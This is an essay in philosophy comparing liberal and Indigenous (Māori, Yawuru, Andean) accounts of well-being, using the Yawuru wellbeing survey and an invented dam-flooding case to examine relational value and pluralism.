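# Well-being across Indigenous and liberal value systems, and the question of whose values count

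## What a theory of well-being is, and why Indigenous and liberal accounts differ

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean what makes a life go well for the person who lives it. People disagree about what that is, and some of the disagreement reflects differences between cultures. Many liberal accounts centre on the individual and on choice, while many Indigenous accounts centre on relations with kin, ancestors and a particular stretch of land or water. On these Indigenous accounts, breaking those relations is a harm that extra income or options may not repair. A government acts on some idea of well-being whenever it approves a mine or sets compensation, and the people who live with the result may not share that idea.

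The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses the example of a Vermeer painting to separate well-being from other kinds of value. The painting's serenity is a kind of goodness, but it is not good *for* the painting. Similarly, a gift to charity may be morally good, and good for the people it helps, whether or not it is good for the giver. So a person can believe that a dam would leave most people better off and still think it wrong to build because it breaks a treaty. She can also believe that a wild river makes the world better even if nobody ever sees it. That belief is about the value of the world, and it concerns well-being only if a river is the sort of thing for which life can go well or badly.

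In 1903, the philosopher G. E. Moore argued that the phrase "good for me" made no sense. He thought a person who calls pleasure good for her can mean only that the pleasure is good, or that her having it is good. The usual reply is that Moore's version leaves out whose life has improved, which people need to know in a dispute over who gains and who loses.

### Hedonism, desire theories and objective lists

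A theory of well-being is an account of which things make a life go well and why they are good for the person who has them. Philosophers usually sort the candidates into three categories.

Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured both by their intensity and duration. Hedonism is appealing because it is hard to see how something could benefit a person who gets no enjoyment from it. But on Bentham's measure, an oyster's faint pleasures would add up to a better life than a full human one if the oyster lived long enough. John Stuart Mill tried to avoid this result by ranking pleasures by quality as well as quantity. Critics have replied ever since that whatever makes a pleasure "higher" must be something other than its pleasantness.

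On a desire theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Economists favoured this view because choices reveal preferences, which can be ranked in terms of money, whereas pleasures can't be observed directly. The simplest version fails because it counts even an angry teenager's momentary wish to shoot himself. Defenders therefore look to desires about the shape of a whole life, and to the desires a person would have with full information. The orphan monk example shows why information matters. A young man raised in a monastery is free to leave and become a cook or a gardener, but he stays because he has no conception of either life. He gets what he wants, yet he might have been better off outside. The same worry applies to anyone who has known only one way of living, whether in a city or a village.

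Objective-list theorists name goods, such as knowledge or friendship, that benefit a person whether or not she enjoys or wants them. Some explain the list by saying its items perfect human nature, while others offer no further explanation. Critics find the approach élitist, and some of its defenders answer that a listed good benefits only people who take some pleasure in it or want it. A list can include autonomy, but also kinship or the care of a river. Because the category is so open, *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* dismisses it as an incoherent "everything else bin". We therefore learn very little about an Indigenous account by classifying it as an objective-list theory.

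Robert Nozick's experience machine shows where theories of well-being disagree. The machine gives a person whatever experiences she would most value, and she never learns that they are unreal. Suppose it gives the members of a displaced people a perfect simulation of the river they have lost. A hedonist finds no loss in this, provided the pleasure is the same. A desire theorist does, because these people wanted the river and did not get it. An objective-list theorist who counts the relation to the river as a good also finds a loss, because the simulation does not provide that relation. If the grandchildren grow up in town and no longer want the river, the desire theorist finds no loss for them, while the list theorist may say they are missing something they have never known. Hedonists can reply that people get more pleasure by caring about real things, and that this explains why the machine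 repels us.

### Liberal, relational and collective values

Liberal values are individual autonomy, equal individual rights, and the freedom to form and revise one's own idea of a good life. Their most influential modern statement is John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Corsín Jiménez recounts its argument in his *Introduction* to the anthropological collection *Culture and Well-Being*. Rawls imagined people choosing the institutions of their society without knowing what place they would occupy in it. They would first choose equal basic liberties, then permit inequalities only under certain conditions, including that the arrangement benefit the worst-off most. The institutions distribute "primary goods", which a rational person wants whatever else she wants: rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and a sense of her own worth.

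Rawls put the right before the good, so his institutions distribute the means to a good life and leave people to decide for themselves what such a life is. Critics such as Michael Sandel replied that people reason as members of communities, with debts and loyalties they never chose. Anthropologists have a related complaint about starting with an individual and her options. Corsín Jiménez recalls E. E. Evans-Pritchard's description of happiness among the Nuer of southern Sudan as the state in which a family has several cows in milk, with enough left over to help kinsmen and entertain guests.

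Still, liberal politics and a relational view of the good life are compatible in principle. A person can hold a demanding theory of what makes life go well and also believe that no government may impose it on anyone. The conflict starts with the means people use to pursue a good life. Rawls's primary goods are held by individuals, and income, at least, is useful because people can exchange it for other things. But some of what Indigenous peoples stand to lose is not held individually and cannot be exchanged.

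Environmental researchers use the term "relational value" for value that attaches to a particular relationship and has no substitute. Himes and Muraca (2018), in *Relational values*, contrast it with instrumental value, which a thing has as a means and which any equally good means could provide. One of their examples is a native language, which shapes what people are able to prefer and is not itself chosen by comparing languages. Another is Pacific salmon. Himes and Muraca argue that a government that values the fish only as food and income will offer Indigenous communities money for a lost fishery and believe it has fully compensated them.

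James (2022), in *Against Relational Value*, criticizes the term "relational value" using the case of Oak Flat, a stretch of crags and oak woodland east of Phoenix, Arizona. The land is sacred to the San Carlos Apache, and a mining company plans to extract copper from beneath it. Wendsler Nosie Sr., a former chairman of the tribe, has called Oak Flat "part of our identity as a people". If Oak Flat mattered only for the benefits it supplies, another place that supplied the same benefits would do just as well, and Nosie's words imply that none would. James accepts this but objects that every instrument also has its value through a relation to its end, so "relational" is a poor name for what sets Oak Flat apart. He prefers "constitutive value", the value a thing has as part of a valuable whole.

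This is mostly a disagreement about a label, but James's word does show why the loss falls on the person. On this view, the river is part of her good life as well as a cause of it. Some philosophers will object. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a friend's well-being can affect mine without becoming part of mine, and if it did become part of mine, the distinction between what is good for me and what is good for others would collapse. The relational claim can survive this objection if we count my *standing in the relation* to the friend or the river as part of my good, but not how things go for the friend.

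A collective value is one that belongs to a group or that people can enjoy only together. A living language is the clearest example, since its last speaker has nobody to speak it with. Relational and collective values often overlap, but they are not the same. A widow's tie to her husband's grave, for example, may be irreplaceable and hers alone. International law recognises something close to collective value in the *Convention concerning Indigenous and Tribal Peoples in Independent Countries* (1989), a treaty of the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency. Article 13 obliges governments to respect the importance of Indigenous and tribal peoples' relationship with their lands, and "in particular the collective aspects of this relationship". Whether a group can also have well-being of its own, beyond that of its members, is a separate question.

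### Who counts as Indigenous, and why there are no two camps

No UN body has adopted a definition of Indigenous peoples. The United Nations cites a working definition by José Martínez Cobo, who studied discrimination against Indigenous populations as a UN special rapporteur. It covers peoples who have a historical continuity with the societies that lived on their territories before invasion and colonisation, who consider themselves distinct from the surrounding society and are not dominant in it, and who are determined to pass on their land and identity. An individual belongs if she identifies as Indigenous and the people accept her as a member. The ILO convention similarly combines descent and surviving institutions with self-identification. *Who are indigenous peoples?*, a UN fact sheet, advises readers to "identify, rather than define" because Indigenous peoples are so diverse. It lists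 the Lakota, the Maya, the Inuit, the Saami and the Maori among many others, in some 70 countries, and notes that they hold their own diverse concepts of development, so there is no single Indigenous philosophy to compare with liberalism.

Indigenous people also draw on liberal ideas. In 1923 the Haudenosaunee chief Deskaheh went to the League of Nations in Geneva to defend his people's right to live under their own laws and faith and on their own land, but the League did not let him speak. Later, more than 100 Indigenous organisations a year took part in a UN working group on the draft of the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. The General Assembly adopted the declaration in 2007, and it protects both individual and collective rights. These examples show that the two traditions are not isolated from each other. They are imperfect evidence of what people value at home, since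 anyone who wants a hearing at the United Nations has to argue in terms of rights.

Non-Indigenous people hold relational values too. In *Relational values resonate broadly and differently than intrinsic or instrumental values*, Klain, Olmsted and colleagues (2017) presented statements about such values to 400 residents of the north-eastern United States, 253 Costa Rican farmers and 260 tourists in Costa Rica, and concluded that the values resonate widely. One statement compared plants and animals to kin. James doubts that the survey shows much, because nobody has settled what a relational value is. In *Why nature matters*, Himes, Muraca and colleagues (2024) reviewed 239 articles on the values of nature and found so little work rooted in Indigenous and local knowledge that they asked other experts to supply it. "Relational value" is largely an academic term, and a given people may not recognise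 their own thinking in it.

Liberals also differ among themselves. Some count autonomy as part of a good life, so they think a life of unexamined, inherited duties lacks something even if the person is content. Others want only to stop the state from interfering, and don't object to such a life. Liberals also disagree about what justifies liberal politics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006), some philosophers base it on the claim that there are many basic values that cannot be reduced to one, but a defence of toleration does not need that claim.

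### The dam case

An invented example illustrates the disagreement. A region has 1,000 adults, and 100 of them belong to a people whose ancestral river a proposed dam would flood. The other 900 live in town and would get cheaper power. Twenty of the 100 want the dam and 80 do not.

| Group | Adults | Change in well-being for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Townspeople | 900 | +1 | +900 |
| Members of the people who want the dam | 20 | +1 | +20 |
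| Members of the people who oppose it | 80 | −10 | −800 |

The loss of 10 already accounts for the cash compensation paid to the 80. The ILO convention suggests why money might not be enough. When a people has had to leave its land and cannot return, governments must provide land of at least equal quality and legal status wherever possible, or compensation in money or in kind if the people prefer it. But if the tie to this river has relational value, even equal land cannot replace it.

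The numbers are hypothetical, and the unit is open to dispute. There is no agreed way to compare one person's grief with another's electricity bill. Economists avoided the problem by using money as the standard, but that helps little when money has already failed to make up for the loss. Some philosophers hold that certain values cannot be ranked against each other at all, in which case the 10 measures nothing and only stands in for "far more than 1". In the table, the gains exceed the losses by 120, but the two would be equal if each of the 80 people had lost 11.5 instead of 10. The table also has no row for children, later generations, the people as a people, or the river.

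Can one account of well-being describe everything at stake, including the cheaper power and the tie to the river, in terms that both the townspeople and the 80 would recognise? If not, who decides?

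## What Indigenous accounts say a good life consists of

The 80 people who oppose the dam could have different losses in mind, and a score of −10 each does not distinguish between them. They might miss fishing with their grandchildren, feel that their people as a whole has lost something, or believe that the river itself has been harmed. How they would describe the loss depends on which Indigenous people they belong to. Three well-known accounts of a good life come from the Māori of Aotearoa New Zealand, the Yawuru of north-western Australia, and the Quechua and Kichwa speakers of the Andes.

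### Whakapapa, kaitiakitanga and mana

Māori philosophy starts from *whakapapa*, which is usually translated as "genealogy" and literally means "placing in layers." In *Indigenous Philosophy and Intergenerational Justice*, the Māori philosopher Krushil Watene describes it as a system of relationships that runs back to the origins of the universe and forward as far as anyone can imagine. A person's relatives in this system include other people, animals, plants, land, rivers, knowledge, and practices. Whakapapa records separations as well as connections, so people can use it to work out how two relatives are connected and how distantly.

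Everyday Māori reflects the idea. *Whenua* means both land and placenta. A speaker may ask who somebody is with words that literally mean "who are your waters?", and the answer often places the person among rivers, mountains and ancestors. A critic could accept all this as an account of identity but deny that it has anything to do with well-being, since many people descend from someone they never think about. Watene answers that relationships can grow stronger or weaker and that each brings responsibilities in both directions. On her account, well-being consists mainly in relating well, so ancestry alone does not secure it.

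The relationships also outlast the people in them. Watene recalls a Pacific saying that we walk forwards into the past and backwards into the future, because we can see what has happened but not what is coming. Each generation inherits its ancestors' hopes and owes something to its descendants. It depends on those descendants too, since they will decide how to remember it and whether its hopes are fulfilled. Watene concludes that flourishing is not limited to our lifetimes. Some desire theorists can accept this, but hedonists cannot, because the dead feel nothing.

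Many of the duties that come with whakapapa are called *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Watene describes it as the responsibilities that Māori communities carry out to keep relationships between people and their environment flourishing. It depends on local knowledge and experience, and on ways of passing both on. One practice is *rāhui*, a temporary restriction. Communities close a stretch of sea when the fish need to recover, and the tribal community Te Kawerau ā Maki restricted access to the Waitākere forest to slow a disease that was killing its kauri trees. Watene points out that these restrictions can be hard on the people who impose them. A survey that counted visits to the forest would record the rāhui as a loss, even though the community was doing what it thinks living well requires.

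*Mana* is harder to translate. The glossary in *An Indigenous Approach to the Living Standards Framework* (2019), a discussion paper from New Zealand's Ministry for Māori Development (Te Puni Kōkiri) and Treasury, offers words such as "authoritative" and "prestigious". Families and tribes have mana as well as individuals, and other people can enhance or diminish it by the way they treat them. *Just cause* (Ahuriri-Driscoll, McMeeking and colleagues, 2026) discusses He Ara Waiora, a Māori framework that the Treasury uses, in which identity and belonging are forms of mana. The framework places them, with spirit, at the source of well-being, above even laws and institutions. Public-health models usually put them at the other end, among the things an individual experiences. The difference would matter to the 80 opponents of the dam. Counselling might repair their loss if it is a private feeling,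 but if the state has damaged a source of their well-being, counselling treats only a symptom.

The best-known Māori model of health is Te Whare Tapa Whā, which the psychiatrist Mason Durie developed in the 1980s. It compares health to a meeting house whose four walls stand for spirit, mind, body and extended family. If one wall gives way, the whole house is in danger. In this model, family is part of a person's health, not just a support for it. Later versions add land as the ground on which the house stands.

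### Mabu liyan

The Yawuru are the traditional owners of the land and sea around Broome, in the Kimberley region of Western Australia. They call a good life *mabu liyan*. *Mabu* means good or strong, and *liyan* is something like a person's inner spirit. In Bankwest Curtin Economics Centre's *Community Wellbeing from the Ground Up* (2016), some Yawuru people compare liyan to the soul. One woman says she gets a pain in her belly when somebody has affected her liyan, and she has to put that right before she talks to others.

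Participants in the research describe liyan as more than a mood, so hedonism may not fully account for it. A 49-year-old man says that liyan is "not just a description of emotions" but a state of being. A 22-year-old man says he always knew it involved more than himself, and a 70-year-old woman describes bad liyan spreading from two people to their families. Patrick Dodson, a Yawuru leader who was then a senator, says that disrespect makes liyan bad and corrodes both the person and the community.

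Liyan also depends on country, which in Aboriginal English means the land and sea a people belongs to, together with its stories and obligations. The Yawuru trace these stories and obligations to the Bugarrigarra, the time when creative forces shaped the landscape, gave its people their languages and established the law. They speak of *mabu buru*, strong country, and *mabu ngarrungu*, strong community. They hold that mabu liyan comes from the ties between country, people and culture.

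The state broke many of those ties. Western Australia's Aborigines Act of 1905 led to the removal of many Yawuru children and families from Broome. One participant, aged 30, says his grandmother was about four when officials took her away. She struggled with her identity all her life, and he knows none of the culture of the area she came from. If a good life includes such ties, he has suffered a loss that would not show up in his income.

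### The Yawuru Wellbeing Project

In 2006 the Federal Court recognised the Yawuru people's native title, meaning their rights in their traditional land and waters. In 2010 the Yawuru signed a compensation agreement with the state government. Money then went into housing, language teaching and land management. The Yawuru wanted to know whether people's lives were getting better, so they needed some idea of what "better" meant to them.

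Mandy Yap, a doctoral researcher at the Australian National University, led the work with Eunice Yu, a Yawuru woman at the Kimberley Institute in Broome. A committee of Yawuru women and men guided them, and the Bankwest Curtin Economics Centre funded ten local research assistants, all Yawuru women. According to The Conversation's *Community wellbeing best measured from the ground up*, the team worked with the community from 2013 until launching the findings in August 2016.

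Yap and Yu first interviewed people about the good life and liyan, and drew possible indicators of well-being from their answers. Focus groups of women and men chose which indicators to keep. The researchers took the lists back to the community for discussion and then wrote survey questions, some of which are shortened below.

| What a participant said | Indicator | Survey question |
|---|---|---|
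| Someone who catches fish shares them with both sides of the family | Sharing fish and game | Did you share or receive fish or bush food in the last month? |
| The blood cockles have gone, and people's liyan suffers when they see it | Eating bush food and fish in season | Did you eat traditional food in the last 12 months? |
| Old fishing spots are now blocked off | Access to fishing spots | Do you feel able to access your country to hunt and fish? |
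| Respect from Aboriginal and non-Aboriginal people is part of self-determination | Feeling respected by both | How often did you feel respected and your opinions valued? |

The women and the men both picked the indicators for the quality and quantity of the catch, sharing the catch, feeling respected, and sharing Yawuru culture with other people.

The cockle example shows how a participant's concern can be lost when an interview is turned into a survey. The participant was talking about a species that had vanished from the sea, but the survey question is about what a person has eaten. The survey also measured satisfaction with the quality of the catch, which is still a fact about the person. Some loss may be unavoidable. Yap and Yu, in *Operationalising the capability approach*, place their work in what John Taylor calls the "recognition space", where Indigenous ideas meet the categories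 that governments use in their reports. A concern that matches none of those categories is harder to include in a survey.

In May and June 2015 the research assistants surveyed 156 Yawuru adults from a planned stratified random sample of 200. They reached 98 of the 108 women they wanted but only 58 of the 92 men, so the results for men are less certain. Yap and Yu also accept that different interviewees might have given them a different set of indicators.

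The survey found strong ties to family and country. About 93 per cent of respondents described their connection to family as strong or very strong, and more than 90 per cent had learnt to hunt and fish as children. About half said at least half of the fish and meat they had eaten in the previous month was their own catch or a gift. About 80 per cent felt able to access country to hunt and fish, but only about two-thirds felt able to go there to practise traditional culture. When asked about pressing issues, about 70 per cent named jobs and almost as many named the management of country and land.

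Nearly three-quarters of both women and men were satisfied or very satisfied with their lives. A government that asked only about life satisfaction would have found few problems and missed what people said about access and control. A list of indicators does not show how much each one should count. The Lowitja Institute, an Australian Indigenous health research body, says Yawuru women and men were to rank the indicators in a later project so that their own priorities could set the weights in a well-being index.

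### Rights, respect and personal control

Yawuru participants counted rights and personal control as part of mabu liyan, so it should not be treated as the opposite of liberal individualism. In *Expressions of Indigenous rights and self-determination from the ground up*, Yap and Yu quote a 34-year-old woman who calls human rights fundamental to well-being and recalls that her grandparents did not have them. Another woman says in the survey report that a good life includes a safe place where she is free to be herself. Yap and Yu conclude that self-determination is both part of mabu liyan and a way to achieve it. Their survey figures show where people felt they had control and where they did not.

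| Survey response | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Total or quite a lot of control over what happens to me | 90.8% | 82.8% |
| Total or quite a lot of control over what happens to my family | 50.0% | 42.9% |
| Total or quite a lot of control over what happens on my country | 18.4% | 19.3% |
| Felt respected most or all of the time | 51.0% | 63.6% |
| Felt vulnerable to discrimination little or none of the time | 74.4% | 76.4% |

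The Yawuru were doing well on a measure limited to people's own lives, but they had far less control over the land they share. Part of that difference may not be specific to the Yawuru, since people anywhere feel more in control of themselves than of their surroundings, and the survey had no comparison group. But about one in five respondents also made the more specific complaint that they had no opportunity to influence how land and sea are managed.

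Many participants thought that having a say in development would itself reduce the harm it does to them. A 41-year-old man suggested that local rangers could monitor the water and report to the mining company, so that the Yawuru would have some control over the process. If having a say does reduce the harm, nobody can set the loss in the dam case at 10 before the decision is made, because its size depends partly on whether the 80 had any real influence over the outcome.

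Some liberals will be less comfortable with the emphasis on respect for elders. A 53-year-old man says this respect is "not negotiable", though he is also pleased that staff under 21 at the Yawuru office have a say in where things go. Among people aged 45 and over, 66 per cent felt respected most or all of the time, compared with 46 per cent of those aged 18 to 28. This gap might reflect a tradition of honouring age, but an ordinary workplace might show the same pattern.

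Watene likewise treats self-determination as central to repairing relationships that injustice has damaged. She mostly means a people's control over its own affairs. Te Puni Kōkiri and the Treasury put more emphasis on personal choice. They want people to decide for themselves which outcomes to put first, and they refer to the needs of "collectives and the individuals within them".

### Sumak kawsay and Ecuador's constitution

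Watene notes that reciprocity between people and nature is fundamental to the Quechua idea of *allin kawsay*, or living well. People who take from the land owe it something in return, and they live well by keeping up this exchange, not just by having more of what the land yields. The related phrase in Kichwa, the Quechua of Ecuador, is *sumak kawsay*, which means something like a full or beautiful life and became *buen vivir* in Spanish.

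In 2008 Ecuadorians approved a new constitution by referendum. In its preamble they commit to living together in diversity and in harmony with nature, in order to achieve buen vivir, or sumak kawsay. The constitution grants nature, or Pacha Mama, rights to exist and to regenerate. It also has a chapter on the "rights of buen vivir", which covers water, food, health, education, housing and work, most of which would fit in the constitution of a welfare state.

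This double character led to a dispute over whose idea the state was pursuing. President Rafael Correa's government used buen vivir as the title of its national development plans and paid for social programmes partly with oil revenue. In 2013 it abandoned a proposal to leave the oil under part of Yasuní National Park in the ground. CONAIE, the national confederation of Indigenous organisations, opposed the government over mining and water, and critics accused it of keeping the Kichwa phrase while returning to ordinary development. The government had a case, because the constitution lists health and schooling under buen vivir and both need funding. But reciprocity has largely disappeared from this version, in which officials decide what to take from the land and distribute the proceeds to citizens.

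Indigenous intellectuals and their allies developed sumak kawsay as a political programme largely in the 1990s and 2000s, from older practices and ideas. It is no less Indigenous for being recent, but critics who say the state has corrupted it cannot appeal to an ancient code.

### Relations, collective goods and the land itself

Outsiders often summarize accounts like these by calling Indigenous well-being "relational". The word covers three claims, and a person can accept one and reject the others.

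All three peoples' accounts support the claim that good relations are part of a good life, and not only a means to it. Fishing feeds people and cheers them up, so a finding that Yawuru who fish are happier would show only that fishing is useful. What people would accept as a substitute is better evidence. One 58-year-old man describes his daughter and her partner coming home with 13 or 14 salmon, and the family discussing how to distribute them. For him, fishing has a "social, cultural and obligatory dimension" that the same number of salmon from a shop would not replace.

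Māori authors evidently don't all give relationships the same role. He Ara Waiora lists relationships among the *means* to well-being, while the ends are spirit, nature and the human element. This only partly conflicts with treating relationships as part of well-being, because Ahuriri-Driscoll and colleagues describe well-being itself as a positive interrelationship between people and the environment.

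Some Indigenous accounts also claim that certain goods belong to a people together. Examples are the Yawuru language and native title, which belongs to the group and is held in trust by a corporation. Peter Yu, who headed the Yawuru development company, Nyamba Buru Yawuru, describes a traditional system of obligation and sharing that fostered mabu liyan "both individually and collectively". Watene calls flourishing a joint endeavour. These accounts could mean only that people enjoy some goods together that none of them could have alone, or, much more strongly, that a people fares well or badly in its own right. Survey respondents judged how their community was going separately from their own lives, but they had different communities in mind. Most meant the Yawuru, and about a third also included non-Indigenous groups.

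The most disputed claim is that a river or a stretch of land can itself fare well or badly. Readers can easily read this claim into statements that don't make it. When a Yawuru man says that anything done to the land is like hurting his people, he is describing harm to the people. The Yawuru aim of strong country comes closer to the claim, since it is distinct from the aim of strong community. So does another man's remark that country will look after you if you look after it. Māori philosophy comes closest, because if the river is a relative and flourishing is joint, then the river takes part in the flourishing. Ahuriri-Driscoll and colleagues also describe *mauri*, or life force, as a property of the universe as well as of people.

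Laws that give rights to nature are weaker evidence than they seem that nature has well-being. New Zealand's Te Urewera Act of 2014 granted legal rights to a forest, as Ecuador had done for Pacha Mama, but companies also have legal rights and nobody infers that they have well-being. In the passage Watene quotes, the Act's stated aim is to strengthen the connection between the forest and the Tūhoe people, which is not the same as the forest's own good. A sceptic can add that nature may be valuable without having well-being, as the Vermeer painting is. The obvious reply is that a river, unlike a painting, can sicken and recover. Whether this shows that a river has well-being depends on whether well-being requires the capacity to feel. The Māori account starts from kinship instead, so it gives people who think feeling is essential little reason to change their minds.

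In the dam case, the claim about relations affects only the size of the −10. The stronger form of the collective claim would add the missing row for the people as a people, and only the claim about the land would add a row for the river.

### Do these accounts romanticise or freeze living traditions?

There is reason to be suspicious of summaries like these, because they pick out the most attractive words in a language, attribute the values they describe to everyone who speaks it, and leave out disagreements and changes of mind. They can also do practical harm. An official who thinks that Yawuru people want only to fish will see little reason to help one of them go to university. Courts may also give Indigenous peoples good reason to stress what has stayed the same, since native title can depend on a finding like the Federal Court's that the Yawuru had maintained their law and customs since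 the Bugarrigarra.

Indigenous authors reply that change is part of the tradition. Watene calls kaitiakitanga a "rich and evolving tradition" and points out that the Polynesians who settled Aotearoa had to develop new knowledge for a radically different environment. Dodson describes a "middle way" in which the Yawuru use the benefits of modernity to support their cultural survival. Yu speaks of "Aboriginal modernity". Nyamba Buru Yawuru's *Mabu Liyan Framework* applies the idea to economic development as well as to language and land. The company Nyamba Buru Yawuru intends to operate as a commercial business, according to the Edmund Rice Centre's *Mabu Liyan*.

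The people in the Bankwest Curtin Economics Centre report are changing their tradition as they carry it on. A 58-year-old man wants to "redefine the contemporary settings of our sense of wellbeing" to include health, income and housing. A 28-year-old woman would like a car and probably her own house. Another woman, aged 34, works 40 hours a week and finds it hard to fit cultural activities into her weekends. One father moved to Perth for his children's schooling and plans to return to Broome to keep up the connection. Almost half the women surveyed had been to church in the past year. Only 15 per cent of adults under 29 had learnt Yawuru as children, but more than 60 per cent of respondents with children or grandchildren said the children were learning it now. Some of the choices people face are painful. The International Science Council describes Yawuru women and men negotiating trade-offs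 between the different parts of living well and competing development on their land and sea.

These replies answer the charge of freezing well, but the charge of romanticising is harder to answer. Watene writes of "many (if not all)" Indigenous peoples and finds relationships at the centre of each philosophy she mentions, from the Anishinaabe of North America to the Quechua. Such general claims leave out disagreements within a people. Te Puni Kōkiri and the Treasury themselves cite good evidence that the determinants of subjective well-being vary little between cultures, and say the difference lies in how people understand those determinants. Dodson wants each people to define its own doctrine locally, which would help, because local research turns up less flattering facts. About one Yawuru respondent in ten, for example, thought the community was struggling, and some named alcohol and drugs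 as pressing issues.

Still, an account of the good life describes an ideal, and people can fall short of an ideal without discrediting it. Few liberals would reject autonomy because many people adopt their neighbours' opinions. Mabu liyan should be judged the same way, as long as nobody treats it as proof of what a particular Yawuru woman wants.

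## Three things pluralism about well-being can mean

A government that accepted everything in the Māori and Yawuru accounts would still have to decide how to use them alongside the townspeople's ideas of a good life. Philosophers who want room for both often call themselves pluralists, but they mean different things by it. List pluralists think one true list of several basic goods applies to everyone. Conceptual pluralists think there are several legitimate concepts of well-being, each suited to its own context. Pragmatic subjectivists leave open what well-being is, and want public policy to promote whatever its beneficiaries regard as good for them. These views differ on what the dam would destroy, and sometimes on whether to build it.

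### One list of several goods

The case for a list of goods starts from the failures of theories that name only one. *Well-Being and Pluralism* (Mitchell and Alexandrova 2020) gives two examples. If satisfying desires were all that mattered, a heroin addict's next fix would be good for him. If happiness were all that mattered, it would be hard to explain why laborious and frustrating projects can be central to a good life. A list can include both happiness and accomplishment, and an official can use it as a single standard for the townspeople and the river people.

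James Griffin, a moral philosopher at Oxford, drew up a well-known list of "prudential goods", things that are good for the person who has them. Skelton (2011), in *Griffin, James Patrick (1933- )*, explains that Griffin did not regard himself as an objective-list theorist, because he thought objective lists ignored differences in people's tastes and capacities. He held that a life goes well when it satisfies the person's informed desires, those she forms when she appreciates what the thing she wants is really like. The goods are on his list because informed people would want them, and each person's desires and capacities determine how much each good matters in her life. For instance, Griffin thought autonomy was valuable to everyone, but allowed that someone it made very anxious might be better off without it.

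Skelton doubts that Griffin's view makes enough room for individual differences. Griffin would say that a woman who is unmoved by accomplishment lacks understanding. On his view, individual differences can change the balance of goods in a life but not which goods are on the list, and Skelton finds this distinction arbitrary.

A list pluralist also has to compare lives that contain different goods. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking can meet a short set of reasonable-looking conditions, one of which is that no single voter dictates the result. If we treat each good as a voter that ranks lives, it seems to follow that no consistent overall ranking exists unless one good always wins. In *Pluralism and Well-Being Indices*, Qizilbash (1997) defends a variation on Griffin's theory and replies that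 such conditions are not appropriate for well-being. One reason to agree is that Arrow's set-up uses only the order in which each voter ranks the options, but a person comparing two lives can also consider how much friendship each contains. A list pluralist can therefore judge that losing the river is worse than paying more for power, even without a formula for comparing them.

It is less clear who should write the list. Philosophers with similar training have produced different ones:

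| Whose list | Goods |
|---|---|
| Griffin, according to Skelton | Deep personal relations, understanding, accomplishment, enjoyment, and "the components of human existence" (autonomy, liberty and the basic capabilities people need in order to act) |
| Guy Fletcher, according to Mitchell and Alexandrova | Achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect, virtue |
| Brad Hooker | Pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge, autonomy |

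Fletcher, in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, tries to answer the charge that such lists are arbitrary, but the lists still differ. His leaves out autonomy, which is on the other two. He includes virtue, while Hooker, in *The Elements of Well-Being*, denies that living a morally good life is an element of well-being. None of the three lists includes ancestors, land or a language. On Hooker's list, a Māori guardian who keeps up her duties to a forest is better off only if doing so brings her pleasure, friendship or one of the other goods, whereas on Watene's account keeping up those duties is itself a large part of living well.

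An opponent of the dam could try to describe her loss under the list's existing headings. Her tie to the river might count as a deep personal relation, if one can have such a relation with a river, and her years of caring for it might count as an accomplishment. Her hopes for her descendants are harder to place. In *'Wellbeing', 'welfare', 'utility' and 'quality of life'*, Griffin (1998) considers his own wish that people in the twenty-fifth century should flourish. He says that its fulfilment will not make his life better, and that a list can exclude it because it fits under none of the headings. That is plausible when the people are strangers to him, but much less so for someone who thinks of her descendants as relatives who will complete what she began. The list excludes her hope only if it already omits such relationships.

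Suppose Indigenous authors help write the list and add a relationship with one's ancestral land. The dam would now take a basic good from all 100 members of the people, including the 20 who want it built. If each of those 20 loses 10 instead of gaining 1, total losses come to 1,000 against gains of 900, and the dam no longer passes. Any average loss above 5 among the 20 would reverse the result. Griffin could give the river less weight in the lives of those 20, but to be consistent he would also have to tell a member who saw no value in the river that she lacked understanding. The townspeople, who have no ancestral river, would also lack a basic good.

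A list pluralist can avoid these results by listing something more general, such as belonging, which one person finds in a river and another in a street or a trade union. According to Mitchell and Alexandrova, a list this flexible is hardly a single theory. An official would have to get most of the information they need from a description of each context rather than from the list.

### Several concepts of well-being

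Mitchell and Alexandrova accept that well-being can have several components, but they also defend a more radical view. They deny that all uses of the word refer to one underlying thing, that the concept has clear boundaries, and that a proper theory of well-being has to be fully general.

Mitchell and Alexandrova give the example of a palliative-care nurse and an urban planner. The nurse wants to know how a dying patient is doing, perhaps how satisfied he feels. The planner wants to know whether citizens have parks, sports facilities and public services. Mitchell and Alexandrova dispute the obvious response that each sees part of a larger whole, arguing that the nurse would learn nothing more about a retired patient's well-being by also assessing how he was doing at work or as a newborn. If the extra information does not improve the assessment, it is hard to see why the nurse's concept should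 count as part of a larger one.

Gavran Miloš (2026), in *Capabilitarian Well-Being and the Limits of Contextualism*, recounts an earlier example of Alexandrova's about one person. Masha, who is pregnant, falls in the street, and a passer-by judges that she is all right because she can walk. Over dinner, a friend hears about her partner's precarious job and the PhD she gave up, and concludes that she is not doing well. A social worker looks at her savings and supportive family and decides that she is doing well. Alexandrova infers that context changes what well-being consists in, as well as how much of it is enough.

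On this view, mabu liyan can be a concept of well-being in its own right, without having to be shown to be a kind of happiness or friendship. The Yawuru survey's method also looks good, because the researchers took their concept from the people they were studying. Mitchell and Alexandrova contrast such work with the usual approach in happiness economics, which estimates an equation of the form *W* = α + β*x* + ε. Here *W* is the well-being a person reports at a given time, *x* stands for characteristics such as income or employment, β is the strength of their association with *W*, α is a constant, and ε covers error and unobserved factors. In practice *W* is nearly always life satisfaction. Defenders of this measure call it democratic, since respondents can judge their lives by any standard they like. Mitchell and Alexandrova answer that respondents have no chance to discuss what well-being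 means, or to reject the idea that a life is something to be satisfied with, like a product. In the dam case, an economist who took *x* from the official statistics would leave the tie to the river in the error term.

A conceptual pluralist would describe a gain and a loss in the dam case without adding them up. The region gains cheaper power under the planner's concept of well-being. Under the river people's own concept, many lives get worse because of something like a broken relationship between the living, their ancestors and the water. The surplus of 120 is only the result of applying one more concept, and the fact that it covers everybody gives it no special authority.

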